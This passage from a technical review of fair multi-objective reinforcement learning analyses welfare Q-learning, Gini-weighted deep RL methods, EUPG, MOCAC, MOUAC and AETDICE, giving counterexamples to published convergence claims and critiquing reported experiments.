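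The mismatch does no harm at the last decision of an episode if each action's final reward is certain. The forecast then equals the final reward, so R + γᵏ · Q(s, a) is exactly the total reward each person will end up with. In the n-person example, where the agent must leave out whoever has already been rewarded, welfare Q-learning reaches a Nash welfare of 1, compared with 1/n for every state-only policy. It stores one vector for each of the n actions in the final state and needs no separate state for each person who might have been rewarded.

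Earlier decisions are harder, as the extended two-round example from Vamplew and Foale shows. Under max-min welfare, the best policy turns down a safe option worth 3 for a gamble worth 4, because the agent can even out the rewards in round two.

In round two, the table's forecasts are (4, 0) for rewarding the first person and (0, 4) for rewarding the second. Both have a minimum of 0, so step 5 must break a tie. Suppose it always picks the second person. The gamble's average reward in round one is (2, 2), so the table's forecast for gambling is (2, 2) + (0, 4) = (2, 6), which is worth 2. The agent therefore takes the safe option, which is worth 3, even though it would have evened out the rewards correctly in round two if it had gambled.

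If the agent breaks ties at random instead, the forecast for round two averages (2, 2), the gamble's forecast becomes (4, 4), and the agent gambles. The tie-breaking rule, which many programmers would leave to a library function, therefore determines whether the agent gets 3 or 4.

Under Nash welfare, the same forecast of (2, 6) is worth √12, or about 3.46, so the agent correctly gambles even with the fixed tie-break. This is partly luck, because the forecast undervalues the gamble, which is worth 4. If the safe option ended at (3.5, 3.5), the agent would wrongly refuse the gamble. Under Gini weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the forecast is worth 3.2, which also beats (3, 3) but not (3.5, 3.5).

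### Putting the totals in the table

The more common rule for nonlinear goals avoids this mistake by making both the choice of action and the forecasts depend on past reward (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, 2020, *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*). Each forecast becomes Q(s, a, R), and without discounting the agent maximises W(R + Q(s, a, R)). In the two-round example, the table then has separate forecasts for totals of (4, 0) and (0, 4), and the best action is different for each total. Gambling leads to (4, 4) either way, so its forecast is (4, 4) and the agent gambles.

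Recording the totals and the time step would also make the table much larger. In the taxi environment with five queues, 100 steps and at most 20 deliveries, it would multiply the number of state-action pairs by 53,130 × 100, or about 5.3 million. Welfare Q-learning leaves out both. Without the time step, its forecasts in a fixed-horizon task mix experience from early in the episode and near the end.

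But even a table that includes the totals can lead the agent to the wrong choice if it stores average rewards for each person. Fan and colleagues give the example of a choice between a lottery with equal chances of (1, 0) and (0, 1) and a sure (0.5 − ε, 0.5 − ε). The forecast for the lottery is (0.5, 0.5), so Welfare Q-learning picks it, although its expected Nash welfare is 0. Including the totals doesn't help because they are (0, 0) when the agent chooses.

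The agent also has no guarantee of doing well on the welfare of expected returns, even though it applies W to averages. Vamplew and colleagues illustrate this general difficulty with an example about a spaceship rather than fairness. The ship must travel to another planet and back, and its agent should minimise travel time while keeping the average chance of success above 88%. The best deterministic policy takes a direct route out, with a 90% chance of success, and a safe, slow route back. The round trip takes 14.5 units of time on average.

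A learning agent works out the return trip first. From the far planet, it chooses the direct route because that succeeds 90% of the time, which is above the threshold. Also taking the direct route out would lower the overall chance of success to 81%, so the agent has to take the slow route out. The whole trip then has the same 90% chance of success but takes 19.9 units of time. The totals don't help because they describe only the episode so far, and the right choice on the return trip depends on how often the ship fails to reach the far planet.

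Ordinary Q-learning on the full augmented state (s, R, t) avoids these problems. If the agent's only reward is W(R) at the end, each table entry is a single number that estimates expected welfare. The classical convergence theorem for Q-learning applies if there are finitely many augmented states, the agent keeps trying every action in each of them, and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. Welfare Q-learning uses a smaller table but lacks this guarantee.

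### The error in the convergence proof

Fan and colleagues claim that welfare Q-learning converges because its update is a contraction. Suppose the agent could update every entry of a table at once, using exact averages instead of single experiences. The update is a contraction if it shrinks the distance between any two tables to at most γ times what it was. Repeating such an update leads every starting table to the same final table.

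The update isn't a contraction, as two nearly identical tables show. Take a state with two actions, and let W be Nash welfare.

| | First action | Second action | Selected for the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| One table | (4.01, 1) | (1, 4) | (4.01, 1) |
| Other table | (4, 1) | (1, 4.01) | (1, 4.01) |

Corresponding entries in the two tables differ by at most 0.01, but the selected vectors differ by 3.01 for each person. At γ = 0.9, the updated forecasts for an action that always leads to this state would differ by about 2.71. If the update were a contraction with factor γ, they would differ by at most 0.009. The same tables are a counterexample for Gini welfare with any positive weights, because the two actions give nearly equal welfare but favor different people.

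The proof in Fan and colleagues' appendix adapts one from *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (Yang, Sun and Narasimhan, 2019). The algorithm in that earlier paper also stores vectors but handles only weighted sums. It learns good policies for every set of weights at once, so a user can choose the weights later.

Yang and colleagues measure the distance between two tables by the difference in their weighted sums. Suppose the best weighted sum is 10 in the first table and 8 in the second. The action with a weighted sum of 10 in the first table has at most 8 in the second, so the tables differ by at least 2 on that action. The gap between the best weighted sums is therefore never larger than the largest gap for a single action, and the discount factor then shrinks it.

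Fan and colleagues select a vector by its welfare but measure distance separately for each person. Their proof fails where it replaces the vector selected in the second table with that table's vector for the action selected in the first. In the example above, the first person's selected forecasts are 4.01 and 1. The replacement changes the 1 to 4, which reduces the gap from 3.01 to 0.01. This step requires the selected forecast to be at least as large as its replacement, but 1 is less than 4. The selected vector has the highest welfare in its table, but not necessarily the highest forecast for each person.

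Measuring distance by welfare instead would fix that step but break another, because adding the same reward to two vectors can change the difference in their welfare. The vectors (4, 1) and (1, 4) have the same Nash welfare, so the distance between them would be 0. Adding a reward of (0, 3) to both gives (4, 4) and (1, 7), which have Nash welfares of 4 and about 2.6. With a weighted sum, the reward adds the same amount to both sides and leaves the gap unchanged, which is also why an agent with a weighted sum can ignore the past.

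### A table that never settles

Welfare Q-learning's update may have no final table to converge to, even in a very small environment. Suppose there is one state and two actions, which the agent can repeat forever. The first action gives a reward of (1, 0), the second gives (0, 1), and γ is 0.9.

If the table had settled with the first action selected, that action's forecast would be (10, 0). The second action's forecast would be (0, 1) + 0.9 · (10, 0) = (9, 1). Its Nash welfare is 3 rather than 0, so the update would select the second action instead. Likewise, if the table had settled with the second action selected, the update would switch to the first. So no table stays the same under the update. The same is true for max-min welfare and for Gini welfare with strictly decreasing weights.

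Repeatedly updating the whole table makes the selected vector alternate between about (5.26, 4.74) and (4.74, 5.26), because each update gives the next unit to the person with the lower forecast reward.

The actual algorithm changes one entry at a time, usually by a small amount, so the entries may settle. In this example, they could settle near (5.5, 4.5) and (4.5, 5.5), which have the same welfare. If the agent selects each half the time, the changes cancel out. The cycle also does little harm to the agent's choices. Both forecasts include the same future rewards, so they always differ by (1, −1) after a full update, and the totals in step 3 lead the agent to reward whoever is behind.

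There is therefore no proof that welfare Q-learning converges in general with small, shrinking steps, though the example doesn't rule out convergence. It only disproves the stronger claim that the full update always leads to a single final table.

There appears to be no published correction. In 2025, Peng and two colleagues, all of whom worked on the 2023 paper, still grouped it with algorithms that have "desirable convergence properties", though they said these algorithms lack guarantees about how close they come to the best achievable welfare.

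The table does settle, apart from ties, if the agent can never visit the same state twice in an episode. Forecasts for the last decision depend only on final rewards, so they approach the true averages if the agent keeps trying every action and its learning rate shrinks suitably. Once they are accurate enough, step 5 always selects the same action for that decision. The forecasts one step earlier then have a fixed target, so they settle in the same way, and so on back to the start. If two actions have exactly the same welfare, chance variation in the forecasts can keep changing which one step 5 selects.

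A designer can ensure that states never repeat by adding the time step to the state, which makes the table T times larger. The table then converges, but its forecasts can still be wrong. The extended two-round example already has no repeated states, yet its table settles on the wrong choice under max-min welfare with a fixed tie-break.

### The taxi and resource-gathering experiments

Fan and colleagues tested welfare Q-learning in two simulated environments. The first is the taxi environment that Peng and colleagues later used for RAVI, where each queue of passengers counts as one person. In the second, the agent gathers several kinds of resource, and each kind counts as one person. In both, the agent seeks high Nash welfare by trying to maximize the smoothed sum of logarithms.

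They compared it with three alternatives:

- An agent that maximises a weighted sum of the rewards.
- A mixture of policies, each of which is best for some weighted sum.
- Welfare Q-learning without the running totals in step 3, so that the agent chooses the action with the highest W(Q(s, a)).

Welfare Q-learning achieved higher Nash welfare than all three. The third comparison is the most informative because the two agents differ only in whether they use the totals when they act. But if the taxi environment is deterministic, the time step could replace the totals, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of knowing the totals from the benefit of having any memory at all. Testing a version of the third agent that was also given the time step would have shown how much of the gain came from the totals themselves.

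The agent took longer to learn when there were more people to serve. This is probably partly because, if the table starts at zero, every action has a Nash welfare of 0 until the totals and forecasts together include something for everyone, which takes more exploration with each additional queue. Smoothing helps because it lets the agent distinguish a plan that serves three of five queues from one that serves two. In the taxi environment, more queues also mean more states, because the state has to record which queue's passenger is on board.

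Fan and colleagues also multiplied some of the rewards by a constant, and the agent still learned well. Without smoothing, rescaling one person's rewards doesn't change how Nash welfare ranks the options, so an agent whose table starts at zero would make the same choices, given the same random draws. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether this still holds with smoothing. An agent that maximises a weighted sum would need new weights after the rescaling.

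These results provide little evidence about the algorithm's weaknesses in random environments. If nothing in the taxi environment is random, an action can't lead to a lottery like the one between (1, 0) and (0, 1), so storing averages does less harm. The forecasts can still be wrong because they don't account for the past. In Peng and colleagues' later taxi tests, welfare Q-learning never scored higher than RAVI, and on max-min welfare it scored close to 0 with three or more queues. Ties may explain much of that, because under max-min welfare any plan forecast to leave out even one queue is worth 0. For much of its training, the agent therefore can't tell which of those plans comes closest to serving everyone.

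## Deep reinforcement learning with Gini-weighted welfare

Tables become impractical when the state is large or continuous. At a road junction, for example, the state may include the waiting time and traffic density in each of eight lanes. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, which takes the state as input and can make forecasts even for states it hasn't seen. In 2020, Siddique and colleagues adapted three standard deep methods to Gini welfare. Their objective is the welfare of expected returns, so in principle their agents don't need running totals if they can randomise. Later papers in this line of work added the totals anyway.

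### Forecasting a vector with DQN

The first method is the deep Q-network, or DQN, which is Q-learning with a network in place of the table. The adapted version, GGF-DQN, forecasts n numbers for each action, one per person. When the agent takes action a, receives a reward vector r and reaches state s′, training moves the forecast for a towards

r + γ · Q(s′, a*)

where a* is the next action with the highest W(r + γ · Q(s′, a*)). The network forecasts vectors because each person's rewards add up over time, while welfare does not.

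Welfare Q-learning has the same target but leaves r out when it picks a*. Including r gives the forecasts a one-step memory. In the earlier one-state environment, where the agent can repeat rewards of (1, 0) or (0, 1) forever and γ is 0.9, Welfare Q-learning's full update never settles. GGF-DQN's forecasts can settle at (5.26, 4.74) for the first action and (4.74, 5.26) for the second, because after rewarding one person the best next step is to reward the other.

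An agent could get these returns by alternating between the two people, but this agent can't alternate because it sees only the state when it chooses an action, and the two forecasts have equal welfare. If it always breaks the tie the same way, one person gets 10 and the other gets nothing.

Siddique and colleagues are only partly right in saying that GGF-DQN optimises expected Gini welfare, a lower bound on their objective. Its rule applies W separately to each possible next state, but the forecast for that state is already an average over everything that may happen later. GGF-DQN therefore chooses Fan and colleagues' lottery over the sure option, as welfare Q-learning does, although the sure option has higher expected Gini welfare.

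### Weights that follow the ranking

The other two methods, A2C and PPO, each train an actor and a critic. The actor outputs a probability for each action, so it can learn to randomise. The critic forecasts future reward, and training makes an action more likely if it turns out better than forecast. In the Gini versions, the critic forecasts a vector with one entry per person, so an action can turn out better than forecast for one person and worse for another. The algorithm then needs weights to combine these differences into one number.

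The weights come from writing Gini welfare as a minimum over all ways of assigning them to people. Suppose the weights are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, and three people have expected returns of (8, 3, 5).

| Weights for persons 1, 2 and 3 | Weighted sum |
|---|---|
| 4/7, 2/7, 1/7 | 6.14 |
| 4/7, 1/7, 2/7 | 6.43 |
| 2/7, 4/7, 1/7 | 4.71 |
| 2/7, 1/7, 4/7 | 5.57 |
| 1/7, 4/7, 2/7 | 4.29 |
| 1/7, 2/7, 4/7 | 4.86 |

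The smallest sum, 4.29, is the Gini welfare. It gives the largest weight to person 2, who is worst off. After a small enough change in the policy, the same row still has the smallest sum. Close to this policy, Gini welfare is therefore an ordinary weighted sum. If Jᵢ is person i's expected return and ∇ means the rate of change as the policy's parameters change, then

∇W(J) = 1/7 · ∇J₁ + 4/7 · ∇J₂ + 2/7 · ∇J₃

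Suppose increasing one parameter changes the three returns at rates of +5, −1 and −1. The plain sum rises at a rate of 3, so an ordinary agent would increase the parameter. Gini welfare changes at a rate of (5 − 4 − 2)/7 = −1/7, so the Gini agent would decrease it.

If those rates stay constant, decreasing the parameter by 0.5 brings the returns to (5.5, 3.5, 5.5) and welfare to 4.36. Any further decrease would put person 1 below person 3. The two would then swap weights, and welfare's rate of change would become (10 − 4 − 1)/7 = +5/7, so the agent would increase the parameter again. The best value lies where the ranking changes, so with a fixed step size the agent keeps stepping back and forth across it.

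The algorithm ranks people by averaging the critic's forecasts over stored starting states. Each person's weight therefore depends on how they fare on average, not on what has happened in the current episode. In the two-round example, an agent that always rewards the first person in round two has expected returns of (6, 2). The second person then has the larger weight, so training makes the agent reward them more often until it chooses each person with equal probability and expected returns are (4, 4).

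The coin toss already achieves the highest possible score on this objective, so adding each person's running total to the network's input would give the agent no incentive to even out rewards within individual episodes.

### Otters, traffic lights and a data centre

Siddique and colleagues tested their methods on three simulated problems.

| Problem | "People" | What the agent controls | Reward |
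|---|---|---|---|
| Species conservation | Sea otters and the abalone they eat | Measures such as antipoaching or introducing otters | Scaled population density |
| Traffic lights | Four directions at a junction | Which lanes get a green light | Minus the waiting time |
| Data centre | 16 computers | Each computer's bandwidth | Bandwidth, with a penalty for long queues |

The results are averages over 50 training runs for each of the first two problems and 20 for the third, which was tested only with A2C and PPO. From the worst-off to the best-off, each Gini weight is half the one before. With 16 computers, the worst-off has about half the total weight and the best-off has 1/65,535 of it.

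In the results, which are mostly shown as plots, the Gini versions consistently had higher Gini scores than the standard algorithms and a lower coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of people's returns divided by their mean. The standard algorithms had higher average returns, which is what they maximise. GGF-DQN did well on species conservation, but GGF-PPO scored highest on traffic lights. Siddique and colleagues suggest that traffic lights, the harder problem, may need a randomised policy, which DQN can't learn.

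Each Gini score comes from running the finished policy 50 times, averaging each person's returns and applying W to the averages. This matches the paper's objective, but it doesn't measure how evenly returns were distributed among people in any single run.

They also prove a bound on the welfare an agent loses by training on discounted rewards when the designer cares about the long-run average. The loss goes to zero as the discount factor γ approaches 1. However, the proof uses a matrix's spectral radius where it needs the operator norm, which can be larger, so the actual loss may exceed the stated bound. In the traffic problem, GGF-PPO scored about the same with γ at 0.99 and at 0.99999.

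### Giving DQN the running totals

*Fair Deep Reinforcement Learning with Generalized Gini Welfare Functions* (Yu, Siddique and Weng, 2023) kept the welfare of expected returns as the objective but added past rewards to DQN's input. This was partly because GGF-DQN learns only deterministic policies that depend on the current state alone, while the best policy under this objective may need to randomise and can depend on the starting state. *On Welfare-Centric Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Cousins, Asadi and colleagues, 2024) also found this about the best policy. Accumulated rewards can partly replace randomness. In the one-state environment, for example, an agent that sees totals of (1, 0) can reward the second person next.

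The network receives the state and the discounted totals divided by λ = 1 + γ + … + γ^(k−1), where k is the number of steps so far. The resulting average reward per step stays in a fixed range but doesn't show how much each person has received in total. Ignoring discounting, an average of (1, 0) could mean totals of (1, 0) after one step or (50, 0) after 50. If the last choice is between rewards of (0, 3) and (2, 2), Gini weights of 0.7 and 0.3 favour (2, 2) in the first case and (0, 3) in the second. The network's input is the same in both cases unless the environment's state reveals the time.

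A more serious problem is that the printed rule for choosing actions doesn't add the accumulated totals, R, to the forecast of future reward, Q. It picks the action with the highest W(Q). At the last decision of an episode, each forecast is the average final reward, which doesn't depend on the past if the agent sees the full state. The agent therefore makes the same choice whatever the totals are, apart from ties. The forecasts one step earlier then don't depend on the totals either, and so on back to the start. In the two-round example, the last forecasts are (4, 0) and (0, 4) whoever was rewarded first, so the two actions tie. Comparing W(R + Q), as welfare Q-learning does when it acts, would break the tie correctly. The program may have used a different rule.

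A second variant also learns to randomise. For each state, it solves a small linear program to find the action probabilities whose average forecast has the highest welfare. With forecasts of (1, 0) and (0, 1), it chooses each action half the time, which gives a welfare of 0.5, compared with 0.3 for always choosing the same action.

Yu and colleagues also let some people count for more than others. For example, if three people have importances of 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6, the first counts like four people out of six. With base weights of 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6 and returns of (10, 5, 15), persons 1, 2 and 3 get weights of 2/3, 1/4 and 1/12, and the score is 9.17. Person 2 is worst off but gets a smaller weight than person 1 because person 1 has most of the importance. When everyone is equally important, the measure reduces to ordinary Gini welfare.

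Their experiments used the same three problems, with ten runs each. On species conservation, they gave otters an importance of 0.9 because abalone naturally reach much higher densities. They compared standard DQN, the Gini version, the version with totals, and the version with totals and randomised actions. Each successive version nearly always had a higher average density, a higher minimum of the two densities, a higher welfare score and a lower coefficient of variation than the one before. They report a similar pattern for traffic lights.

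Of the comparisons in this work, the one between the second and third versions comes closest to testing the effect of adding the totals. But the third version also drops r from the rule for choosing a*, so the comparison doesn't isolate that effect. The agent also observes only part of the state: one of 21 levels for otters and one of 39 for abalone, but not the abalone's ages or survival rates. The totals reflect past densities, which may help the agent infer these hidden values even if its objective ignores fairness.

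In support of this explanation, both versions with totals had a higher average density than standard DQN, even though standard DQN maximises average density. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the hidden part of the state. The totals were useful in this problem, but the comparison doesn't show that they helped the agent to correct past unfairness.

### One network for many sets of weights

A designer may not know the Gini weights before training. In *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026, first published in 2025), Siddique, Li and Cao feed the weights to the network along with the state, so that users can choose them after training. Yang and colleagues' Envelope algorithm does the same for weighted sums. The new method has three versions: one without accumulated rewards in the state, one with them, and one with both accumulated rewards and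 randomised actions. The stated objective is again the welfare of expected returns.

Their printed rule has the same gap as the 2023 rule, as their example shows. An agent with totals of (10, 0) must choose between final rewards of (0, 10) and (5, 5). With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the final totals score 10 after the first choice and 7 after the second. But the rule compares only forecast rewards, which score 2 and 5, so it picks (5, 5), which the example is meant to rule out.

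They also state that some history-dependent policy achieves higher welfare than every state-only policy. Their proposition shows only that the best history-dependent policy does at least as well, which is true whenever a set of policies is enlarged. The 2020 lemma rules out a strict improvement under their objective when rewards are discounted and policies can be randomised.

According to another proposition, a fair policy can always be found among those that are best for some weighted sum. This holds if the agent may randomise, but it can fail for deterministic policies, the only kind their first two versions learn. Suppose the agent chooses once between (4, 0), (0, 4) and (1.9, 1.9). The third option is never best for a weighted sum. If the weights sum to 1, the larger is at least 0.5, so one of the other options scores at least 2. Under Gini weights of 0.9 for the worse-off person and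 0.1 for the other, the third option scores 1.9 and the others score 0.4.

The experiments covered species conservation, a 5×5 grid where the agent gathers three kinds of resource, and an online shop that chooses which of seven products to advertise. In the paper's plots, the version with totals had higher Gini scores than the version without. The next table gives the average hypervolume over five runs, which measures how large a range of outcomes the learned policies cover, in units of 10⁴, 10⁵ and 10⁹ for the three problems.

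| Method | Species | Resources | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope | 2.35 | 17.51 | 10.55 |
| Gini, no totals | 2.22 | 16.92 | 10.45 |
| Gini, with totals | 2.34 | 20.38 | 10.51 |
| Gini, with totals and randomised actions | 2.91 | 24.40 | 10.62 |

Adding the totals raised hypervolume by about 5% for species, 20% for resources and less than 1% for advertising. The largest gain is hard to attribute to the totals, because the state in the resource problem already includes how many of each resource the agent has collected. The change in the update rule or chance differences between the five runs could explain it. Hypervolume also doesn't measure fairness, since policies that each favour one person can cover a wide range of outcomes.

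### Adjusting a policy after training

In the 2026 paper on inference-time alignment, Siddique and colleagues adjust a trained policy while it runs, so one policy could serve several clients with different ideas of fairness. The QFair critic uses the state and each person's accumulated reward to predict the remaining increase in welfare, whereas predictions under the 2023 rule don't depend on what each person has already received.

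In theory, the adjusted probability of an action is proportional to

π(a | s) · exp(Q(s, R, a)/β)

where π is the original policy, Q is the critic's forecast and β controls how far the agent may depart from π. In the two-round example with Gini weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the critic's last forecasts equal the payments worked out earlier, so after a first reward of (4, 0) the adjustment favours the second person.

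The critic learns from episodes in which the original policy acts, with some random actions mixed in. It therefore predicts the outcome of continuing with that policy, not what the adjusted agent would achieve. Suppose the agent can choose a safe (3.5, 3.5) instead of the gamble in round one, and the original policy tosses a coin in round two. The critic values the gamble at 3.2 and pushes the agent towards the safe option. But after gambling, a strongly adjusted agent would even out the rewards and could get close to 4.

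In practice the method also rescales the critic's forecasts in each state to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two actions, forecasts of 5.00 and 5.01 become the same pair of numbers as forecasts of 0 and 10, so the agent gets an equally strong push towards fairness whether the choice matters a lot or very little.

Over 20 runs on species conservation, the adjusted policies had the lowest coefficients of variation and the highest minimum populations. Their welfare scores often matched, and sometimes exceeded, those of agents trained on Gini welfare from the start. In the harvest problem, an agent gathers four crops that regrow at different rates on a 10×10 grid. The table shows averages over five runs, and "GGF" marks the 2020 methods, which don't use totals.

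| Method | Total reward | Worst-off crop | Best-off crop | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 700 | 0.01 | 700 | 1.00 |
| Adjusted PPO | 804 | 0.03 | 724 | 0.88 |
| GGF-PPO | 483 | 52.12 | 203 | 0.28 |
| A2C | 600 | 0.01 | 600 | 1.00 |
| Adjusted A2C | 695 | 0.02 | 625 | 0.92 |
| GGF-A2C | 614 | 0.00 | 613 | 1.00 |
| DQN | 530 | 0.09 | 506 | 0.95 |
| Adjusted DQN | 639 | 0.22 | 574 | 0.93 |
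| GGF-DQN | 619 | 0.05 | 559 | 0.87 |

(The last column appears to use a scale on which 1 means that a single crop provides all the reward. The usual formula would give about 1.73 for plain PPO.)

Siddique and colleagues describe the adjusted policies as both fair and efficient, but they all leave the worst-off crop with almost nothing. Only GGF-PPO, which doesn't use totals, avoids this, but it earns the lowest total reward. If the Gini weights halve with each rank, as in 2020, Gini welfare calculated from these averages is about 47 for PPO, between 59 and 64 for adjusted PPO, and between 79 and 87 for GGF-PPO. The last two are ranges because the published results don't give separate rewards for the two middle crops.

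The adjustment also raised total reward by 15 to 21%, although the original policies were trained to maximise it. Those policies must have been well short of the best achievable total, so some of the improvement may come from correcting weak policies rather than from accounting for past rewards.

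## Neural methods for expected welfare

Most of the Gini-weighted methods optimise the welfare of expected returns, and an agent that can randomise does not need running totals of each person's reward to do this. Another group of deep methods optimises expected welfare and gives the network these totals as input. Many of the experiments use objectives such as fish and firewood instead of people, but the algorithms work the same way.

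### Scoring whole episodes

In their 2013 survey of the field, Roijers and colleagues listed the lack of methods for expected welfare as an open problem. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for the Expected Utility of the Return*, Roijers, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2018) proposed expected utility policy gradient (EUPG), which they believed was the first learning algorithm for expected welfare.

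A policy-gradient method runs an episode and then changes the network's parameters to make the actions it took more likely, in proportion to a score. In EUPG, each action in the episode contributes

W(R + R⁺) · ∇ log π(a | s, R, t)

where R is the running totals at that step, R⁺ is the rewards from that step on, and ∇ means the rate of change as the parameters change. R + R⁺ is always the final vector of returns, so every action in an episode gets the same score.

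Averaged over many episodes, these updates point in the direction that raises expected welfare fastest, whatever W is. The parameters affect expected welfare only by making some episodes more likely than others. An episode's probability is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities, and only the action probabilities depend on the parameters. The logarithm of this product is a sum, with one term that depends on the parameters for each action. The method doesn't require a Bellman equation or forecasts.

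The score has to include past rewards. In the two-round example with max-min welfare, after a first reward of (4, 0), EUPG scores rewarding the second person as 4 and rewarding the first as 0. If the score counted only future rewards, both choices would get 0 and the agent would not learn whom to reward in round two.

Roijers, Steckelmacher and Nowé tested this on a task where an agent gathers fish at a river and wood in a forest for a feast. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.1 for fish and 0.9 for wood, and moving between the two places takes one step. Grilling a fish takes two pieces of wood, so W is the smaller of the number of fish and half the number of pieces of wood, rounded down. Suppose the agent is at the river with five steps left and no wood. If it has two fish, it should leave for the forest, which gives an expected W of about 1.65. If it has no fish, it should fish for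 up to two more steps, which gives an expected W of about 0.17.

The fishing experiment compared four versions of the algorithm, which differed in whether the score included past rewards and whether the network received each person's running total. The versions that received the totals did much better on average over 16 runs. This is clearer evidence for running totals than the taxi experiments provide, because fishing is random and all four versions received the time step, so the totals can't have helped just by indicating the time.

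The version that was given the totals but scored only future rewards learned slightly faster than full EUPG at first, then levelled off, and full EUPG slowly overtook it. This is probably because an agent that has left the river for good will catch no more fish, so a score based only on future rewards is 0 whatever it does in the forest.

A second test had 100 states, four objectives and randomly generated rewards. Including past rewards in the score was again essential, but giving the network the totals as input barely changed the final result and slightly slowed learning. Roijers and colleagues conclude that every part of EUPG is necessary, which is true of the two tasks together but not of each one. The second test also provides little evidence about fairness, because its W squares two of the returns and so favours unequal outcomes.

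### What the critic has to predict

EUPG learns slowly because it doesn't separate good actions from bad ones within an episode. A lucky catch raises the score of every action in the episode, including the wasteful ones. An actor-critic method reduces this noise by subtracting a predicted outcome from the actual one. If the prediction doesn't depend on the chosen action, subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged, because the action probabilities always sum to 1.

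For expected welfare, the critic needs to predict more than each person's average future reward. Those averages would overrate Fan and colleagues' lottery between (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose expected Nash welfare is 0. Reymond, Hayes and colleagues addressed this in 2023 with MOCAC, whose critic predicts a probability for each point on a grid of possible future reward vectors. Peng, Pauwels and Baier (2025), in *Multi-Objective Utility Actor Critic with Utility Critic for Nonlinear Utility Function*, describe its method and compare it with their own. (Gao Peng is a different person from the Peng who worked on RAVI.)

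If P(z) is the predicted probability of future rewards z, and k steps have passed, the predicted welfare is

Σ P(z) · W(R + γᵏ · z)

summed over the grid. For the lottery, the critic puts half the probability on each outcome and correctly predicts 0. An action gets credit for the rise in predicted welfare from one step to the next.

The predicted probabilities must depend on the totals because the agent's later choices do. In the two-round example, an agent that evens out rewards always gives the next reward to the second person after (4, 0) and to the first after (0, 4). A critic given only the environment's state would assign each person a probability of one half of receiving that reward, and would predict a max-min welfare of 2 instead of 4.

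The grid is the main drawback. With 11 levels per person, as in Gao Peng and colleagues' rerun of MOCAC, the grid has 121 points for two people, 161,051 for five and about 26 billion for ten. The designer also has to choose the range of rewards the grid covers.

To plan maintenance, *Deep Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Utility-Based Infrastructural Maintenance Optimization* (2024) combines MOCAC's critic with an actor designed for a very large number of possible actions. In a paper separate from their multi-agent work, Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues (2025) use predicted distributions in value-based learning, the family of methods that includes Q-learning.

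If W is fixed in advance, the critic can predict a single number instead of a distribution. In MOUAC, Gao Peng and colleagues train it to predict the expected final welfare given the state and the totals, which is 0 for the lottery. MOCAC's critic predicts the distribution, so a designer can also use it to evaluate the current policy under a different W.

The Bellman equation fails for expected welfare when W is nonlinear, according to both the maintenance paper and Gao Peng and colleagues. Gao Peng and colleagues explain that it does hold on the augmented state, so a critic can learn from its own later predictions. Their formulas include each person's accumulated reward but not the time step, which a task with a fixed horizon may also need.

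MOUAC scores an action by averaging the critic's predictions at all later steps of the episode and subtracting its prediction at the current step. Gao Peng and colleagues give a proof that this introduces no bias. The result holds for an exact critic and episodes of fixed length, but it can fail if the length depends on chance. Suppose an action leads to an expected welfare of 1, which an exact critic predicts at the next step. The episode then either ends with a welfare of 0 or continues for one more step and ends with 2, with equal probability. The average prediction is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5 in the first case and (1 + 2 + 2)/3 ≈ 1.67 in the second, so the mean is about 1.08 rather than 1.

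The length does vary in one of the test environments, a ladder with two rails. Moving forward on one rail rewards the first person, moving forward on the other rewards the second, and crossing between rails gives both a small penalty. Moves sometimes go wrong. MOUAC did best. EUPG learned slowly but finished ahead of MOCAC, which improved quickly and then stopped improving.

MOUAC scored about 1.4 on a 13-step version of the fish-and-wood task. MOCAC scored about 1.3 in this rerun, but Gao Peng and colleagues note that it had reached 1.4 in its original paper. In a test on a 60-rung ladder, they replaced the network with a rule that switches rails when the imbalance between the two totals passes a threshold, so the agent had to learn only the threshold. EUPG and MOUAC both reached a welfare of about 20, the best such a rule can achieve, but MOUAC needed fewer episodes. The critic's clearest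 benefit in these tests is faster learning.

### Learning from recorded episodes

EUPG, MOCAC and MOUAC all need fresh episodes after each change to the policy. Kim and colleagues designed AETDICE for offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns only from recorded episodes. It also covers objectives that lie between expected welfare and the welfare of expected returns.

AETDICE scores a policy by H(E[F(G)]), where G is the vector of each person's return from one episode. F is applied to the returns in each episode, and H combines the resulting averages across episodes. If F leaves the returns unchanged and H is the welfare function W, the score is the welfare of expected returns. If F takes the logarithm of each person's return and H adds up the averages, the score is the expected sum of log returns.

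For objectives in between, Kim and colleagues use a setting b from 0 to 1:

- F turns each return x into (xᵇ − 1)/b, or ln x when b = 0.
- H turns each average y into (y^(1−b) − 1)/(1 − b), or ln y when b = 1, and adds up the results.

At b = 1, F subtracts 1 from each return, so the score is the sum of ln(E[Gᵢ] − 1). This is close to the usual sum of logarithms only when average returns are well above 1.

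One of their examples has three actions, which give two people rewards of (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9). Tossing a coin between the first and third actions maximizes the welfare of expected returns. Always taking (4, 4) has higher expected welfare than the coin toss when b is below 0.5, and lower when b is above 0.5. The two policies tie at b = 0.5 because F then depends on the square roots of the rewards, and the average of √9 and √1 is √4.

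The algorithm has three steps:

1. It goes through each recorded episode and adds the running totals and the time step to every state. It also calculates the payment at each step, F(R + r) − F(R), with one entry per person.
2. It gives each recorded decision a weight, w.
3. It trains a network to imitate the recorded actions, paying more attention to those with larger weights.

The weights come from an optimisation over visit frequencies, similar to the visit counts that showed why state-only policies can suffice. The average of F is the sum of the payments, each multiplied by how often the policy makes that decision in that augmented state. The frequencies obey linear equations and H is concave, so a solution that no small change can improve is the best one overall. AETDICE subtracts a penalty for departing from the frequencies in the data, with a strength of β. With the penalty that Kim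 and colleagues use, the solution is

w = max(0, 1 + e/β)

e = μ · payment + ν(next) − ν(now)

Here ν is a learned forecast of future reward from each augmented state, and μ contains a weight for each person. When a decision turns out better than forecast, e is positive and the network imitates that decision more. A small β lets the policy differ more from the recorded behaviour.

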